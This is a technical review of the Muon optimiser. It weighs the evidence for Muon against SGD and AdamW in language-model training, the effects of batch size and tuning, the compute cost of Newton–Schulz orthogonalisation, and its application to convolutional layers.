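Muon's largest reported leads over SGD come from language models, but these comparisons are also the least reliable. Tao and colleagues trained a 1.34-billion-parameter model on which SGD's loss was nearly double Muon's. The peak learning rate was 0.001, and the paper reports no learning-rate search at this size. On the smaller models, SGD did best at 0.01, the highest rate tested, so its best rate may be higher still. The large model also saw only 1 billion tokens, less than one per parameter, so the result describes the beginning of training.

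*Is your batch size the problem?* (2025), a study of Adam and SGD in language models, searched SGD learning rates up to 1, a hundred times the upper limit used by Tao and colleagues, for models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The two studies used different momentum and gradient clipping, so their rates are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough that SGD could probably have done better in Tao and colleagues' runs with a higher rate. The language-model test in Li and colleagues' associative memory study has a similar weakness, since its search stopped at 0.008 for both rules.

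The gap between Muon, SGD and Adam can almost disappear with small batches. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, trained a 30-million-parameter transformer on 600 million tokens with SGD, Adam, Muon and Adafactor, a variant of Adam that needs less memory. For each batch size from 1 to 4,096 sequences, they ran a dense search over the learning rate and the averaging constants. All four rules did best at the smallest batch size, where they reached similar losses, although SGD had no momentum. The gap widened as batches grew.

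The number of steps helps explain this. With sequences of 512 tokens, a batch size of 1 gives about 1.2 million steps, while a batch size of 4,096 gives 286. Marek and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated update rules help more when a run has few steps, because each step must then be larger and depends on the shape of the loss further from the current weights. The results on minibatch noise suggest another reason. When a batch is very noisy, Muon's average step becomes nearly proportional to the gradient, so Muon should behave more like SGD.

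The same study compared SGD with AdamW, but not Muon, on two larger models. On the model with 124 million parameters, with tuned learning rates, SGD at a batch size of 1 did slightly worse than AdamW at a batch size of 512. On the model with 1.3 billion parameters, SGD matched AdamW, but AdamW used the standard GPT-3 settings without further tuning.

Small batches are impractical for training the largest models, because keeping thousands of processors busy can take millions of tokens per batch. Muon therefore seems to have an advantage over SGD in language models at the batch sizes that large developers use, but none of these experiments measures it well.

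### Muon against AdamW

AdamW is the usual alternative for language models, and estimates of Muon's lead over it vary widely. In *Muon Is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues at Moonshot (2025) estimated that Muon needs about 52% of the computation that AdamW needs to reach the same loss. They added weight decay to Muon, rescaled its updates to match the typical size of AdamW's, and reused the settings they had tuned for AdamW.

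Wen, Hall and colleagues found much smaller gains in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2026), after tuning each optimiser carefully on models of several sizes. Muon and other matrix-based rules were the fastest, but their speed-up over AdamW fell from 1.4 times at about 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Tuning the learning rate alone could make a small model train up to twice as fast as with the GPT-3 settings. An untuned AdamW baseline can therefore account for a speed-up as large as the one Moonshot reported. This also weakens the 1.3-billion-parameter result for SGD.

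Moonshot did tune AdamW, however, so it is unclear why the two estimates differ. They come from different models, data and token budgets.

Other comparisons also find that Muon reaches a lower pretraining loss at small scale, but by varying amounts. *T-MUON* (2026) used a separate learning rate for each rule and reports perplexities for three small models. When these are converted to losses, Muon's lead is 0.036 and 0.024 on two GPT-style models and 0.106 on a LLaMA-style one. In *Spectral Allocation*, Muon's lead over AdamW fell from 0.048 at 124 million parameters to 0.035 at 1 billion. This fits the decline that Wen and colleagues found, though the larger model also trained on more text.

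At least one close variant of Muon trains faster than Muon itself. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) adjusts the momentum for the variability of the gradient before taking the polar factor. One version reached Muon's final loss 1.09 times as fast on a model of 210 million parameters and 1.11 times as fast on one of 720 million, even though its settings had been tuned for Muon. A lower pretraining loss may matter less after fine-tuning, where Li and colleagues found that AdamW can overtake Muon.

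### Very large models

Several developers now use Muon for their main models. Moonshot used it to train Kimi K2, which has about 1 trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. According to the Kimi K2 technical report, Muon alone did not keep training stable in a smaller trial model. Attention scores grew beyond 1,000, so Moonshot added a rule that shrinks the query and key matrices whenever the scores become too large. With this rule, the final run had no loss spikes. The developers of GLM-4.5, a model with 355 billion parameters, also used Muon for most of the weights. Tao and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V4 as another large-scale success.

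These models show that a version of Muon works at the largest scales, but they give little evidence of why. Developers are unlikely to retrain a trillion-parameter model with SGD for comparison. They may also choose Muon because it saves some computation relative to AdamW, or because another company has already solved the engineering problems. In small models, replacing the equal singular values in Muon's update with almost random ones worked nearly as well, so Muon's success at scale does not establish that equal singular values are the cause.

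### What a fair comparison needs

Each rule needs its own search over learning rates, and the search has to continue if the best rate lies at the edge of the range tested, as SGD's did for Tao and colleagues. Tuning at one size is not always enough, because the best settings can change with the model and the batch size. Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two optimisers can reverse as the learning rate falls during training, so a comparison halfway through can rank them wrongly.

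Matching the size of Muon's updates to another optimiser's makes tuning easier, but it works better for AdamW than for SGD. A typical entry of a full-rank polar factor is 1 divided by the square root of the matrix's longer side. Moonshot's shape correction makes a typical entry 0.2 in every matrix, which is close to AdamW's usual value. No constant factor can match Muon's updates to SGD's, because SGD's steps shrink and grow with the gradient. An experiment can include SGD with normalised steps to separate the effect of step size from that of equal singular values.

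Muon runs usually use Adam for the embedding table and output layer. If the rival run uses SGD for everything, any benefit from Adam on rare tokens will look like a benefit of Muon. The fairest test changes the update rule only for the hidden matrices, as Nguyen and colleagues did for the convolutional layers in their CIFAR-10 sweep.

### The cost of orthogonalisation

A rule that needs fewer steps can still take longer, so a comparison should report both step count and running time. For a square matrix of side m, five Newton–Schulz rounds take 30m³ operations. Computing the layer's outputs and gradients for a batch of B tokens takes about 6m²B. The extra work relative to the gradient computation is therefore

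30m³ / 6m²B = 5m/B

For m = 1,024 and a batch of 500,000 tokens, orthogonalisation takes about 1% as much work as computing the gradient. For a single sequence of 512 tokens, it takes ten times as much work as the gradient. SGD doesn't orthogonalise, so its good results at a batch size of 1 are even better when computation is taken into account.

Gorishniy and colleagues trained tabular networks with widths of up to 1,024 on batches of 128 to 1,024 rows, so the formula predicts a large overhead for them. Tuning took 2.98 times as long with Muon as with AdamW for plain MLPs, but only 1.18 times as long for TabM, which trains an ensemble of MLPs with shared weights. In the eight-epoch CIFAR-10 test, Muon took only 3% longer to run than SGD.

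In large language models, the measured overhead is often greater than the formula suggests, because developers split each matrix across several processors, which must exchange their parts before computing the polar factor of the whole matrix. *MuonBP* avoids most of this communication by having each processor orthogonalise its own block and orthogonalising the full matrix only periodically.

*Gram Newton-Schulz* reduces the arithmetic instead. Each Newton–Schulz round multiplies X by a polynomial in XXᵀ, a square matrix whose side is X's shorter side. All the rounds can therefore work on this smaller matrix, with a single multiplication by X at the end. For an m × 4m matrix, this lowers the number of operations in five rounds from 90m³ to about 50m³. Since XXᵀ is symmetric, the program can save more by computing only half of its entries.

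Such savings matter when the speed-up is small. Suppose AdamW needs 1.1 times as many steps as Muon, and the rest of each step takes equally long with both. Muon then trains about 8% faster if Newton–Schulz takes 2% of its training time, the low end of the range given earlier, but about 9% slower if it takes 17%, the high end.

### Convolutions and more accurate orthogonalisation

More exact orthogonalisation can also make training worse. A convolutional layer slides small filters, usually 3 × 3 pixels, across an image, with one filter for each pair of input and output channels. Standard Muon code flattens these filters into a matrix with one row per output channel and takes its polar factor. But because the filters slide, the layer is equivalent to a much larger matrix, whose singular values generally remain unequal after this step. On real gradients, Boissin and colleagues found that the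 flattened update had a spectral norm of about 1 as a matrix but about 3 as a convolution.

Conv-NS, an alternative to flattening the filters, applies Newton–Schulz to the convolution itself and crops the filters back to their original size after every round. It performed about as well as the flattened version, reaching 93.98% accuracy against 94.02% after eight epochs on CIFAR-10 and 74.5% against 74.8% after 30 epochs on ImageNet.

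Additional rounds brought the convolution's singular values closer to 1, but accuracy after one epoch on CIFAR-10 rose and then fell:

| Conv-NS rounds | Validation accuracy | Training loss | Tuned learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.9% | 1.169 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 86.4% | 1.152 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 87.6% | 1.135 | 0.49 |
| 25 | 86.4% | 1.157 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 85.1% | 1.182 | 0.09 |

Each row has its own tuned learning rate and momentum, so a poor step size is unlikely to explain the decline. In eight-epoch runs with a shared learning rate, models also generally learned more slowly with 100 rounds than with intermediate numbers of rounds.

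Boissin and colleagues suggest that requiring equal singular values is too strict for a convolution. A convolution has far fewer weights than the large matrix it represents, so making all of that matrix's singular values equal can rule out better steps.

For example, a filter with three weights in a row and a single input and output channel has all its singular values equal to 1 only if one weight is 1 or −1 and the other two are 0. If the gradient is (1, 1, −1), the best such step lowers the linearised loss by 1. The step −(1, 1, −1)/√5 also has spectral norm 1, but its singular values range from 0.45 to 1, and it lowers the linearised loss by 3/√5, or about 1.34. Flattening gives a longer step in the same direction.

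The decline may also occur because extra rounds enlarge weak directions, which slowed exact SpecGD on some quadratic problems. The sweep covers one small network for one epoch, so the best number of rounds could well differ in longer training.
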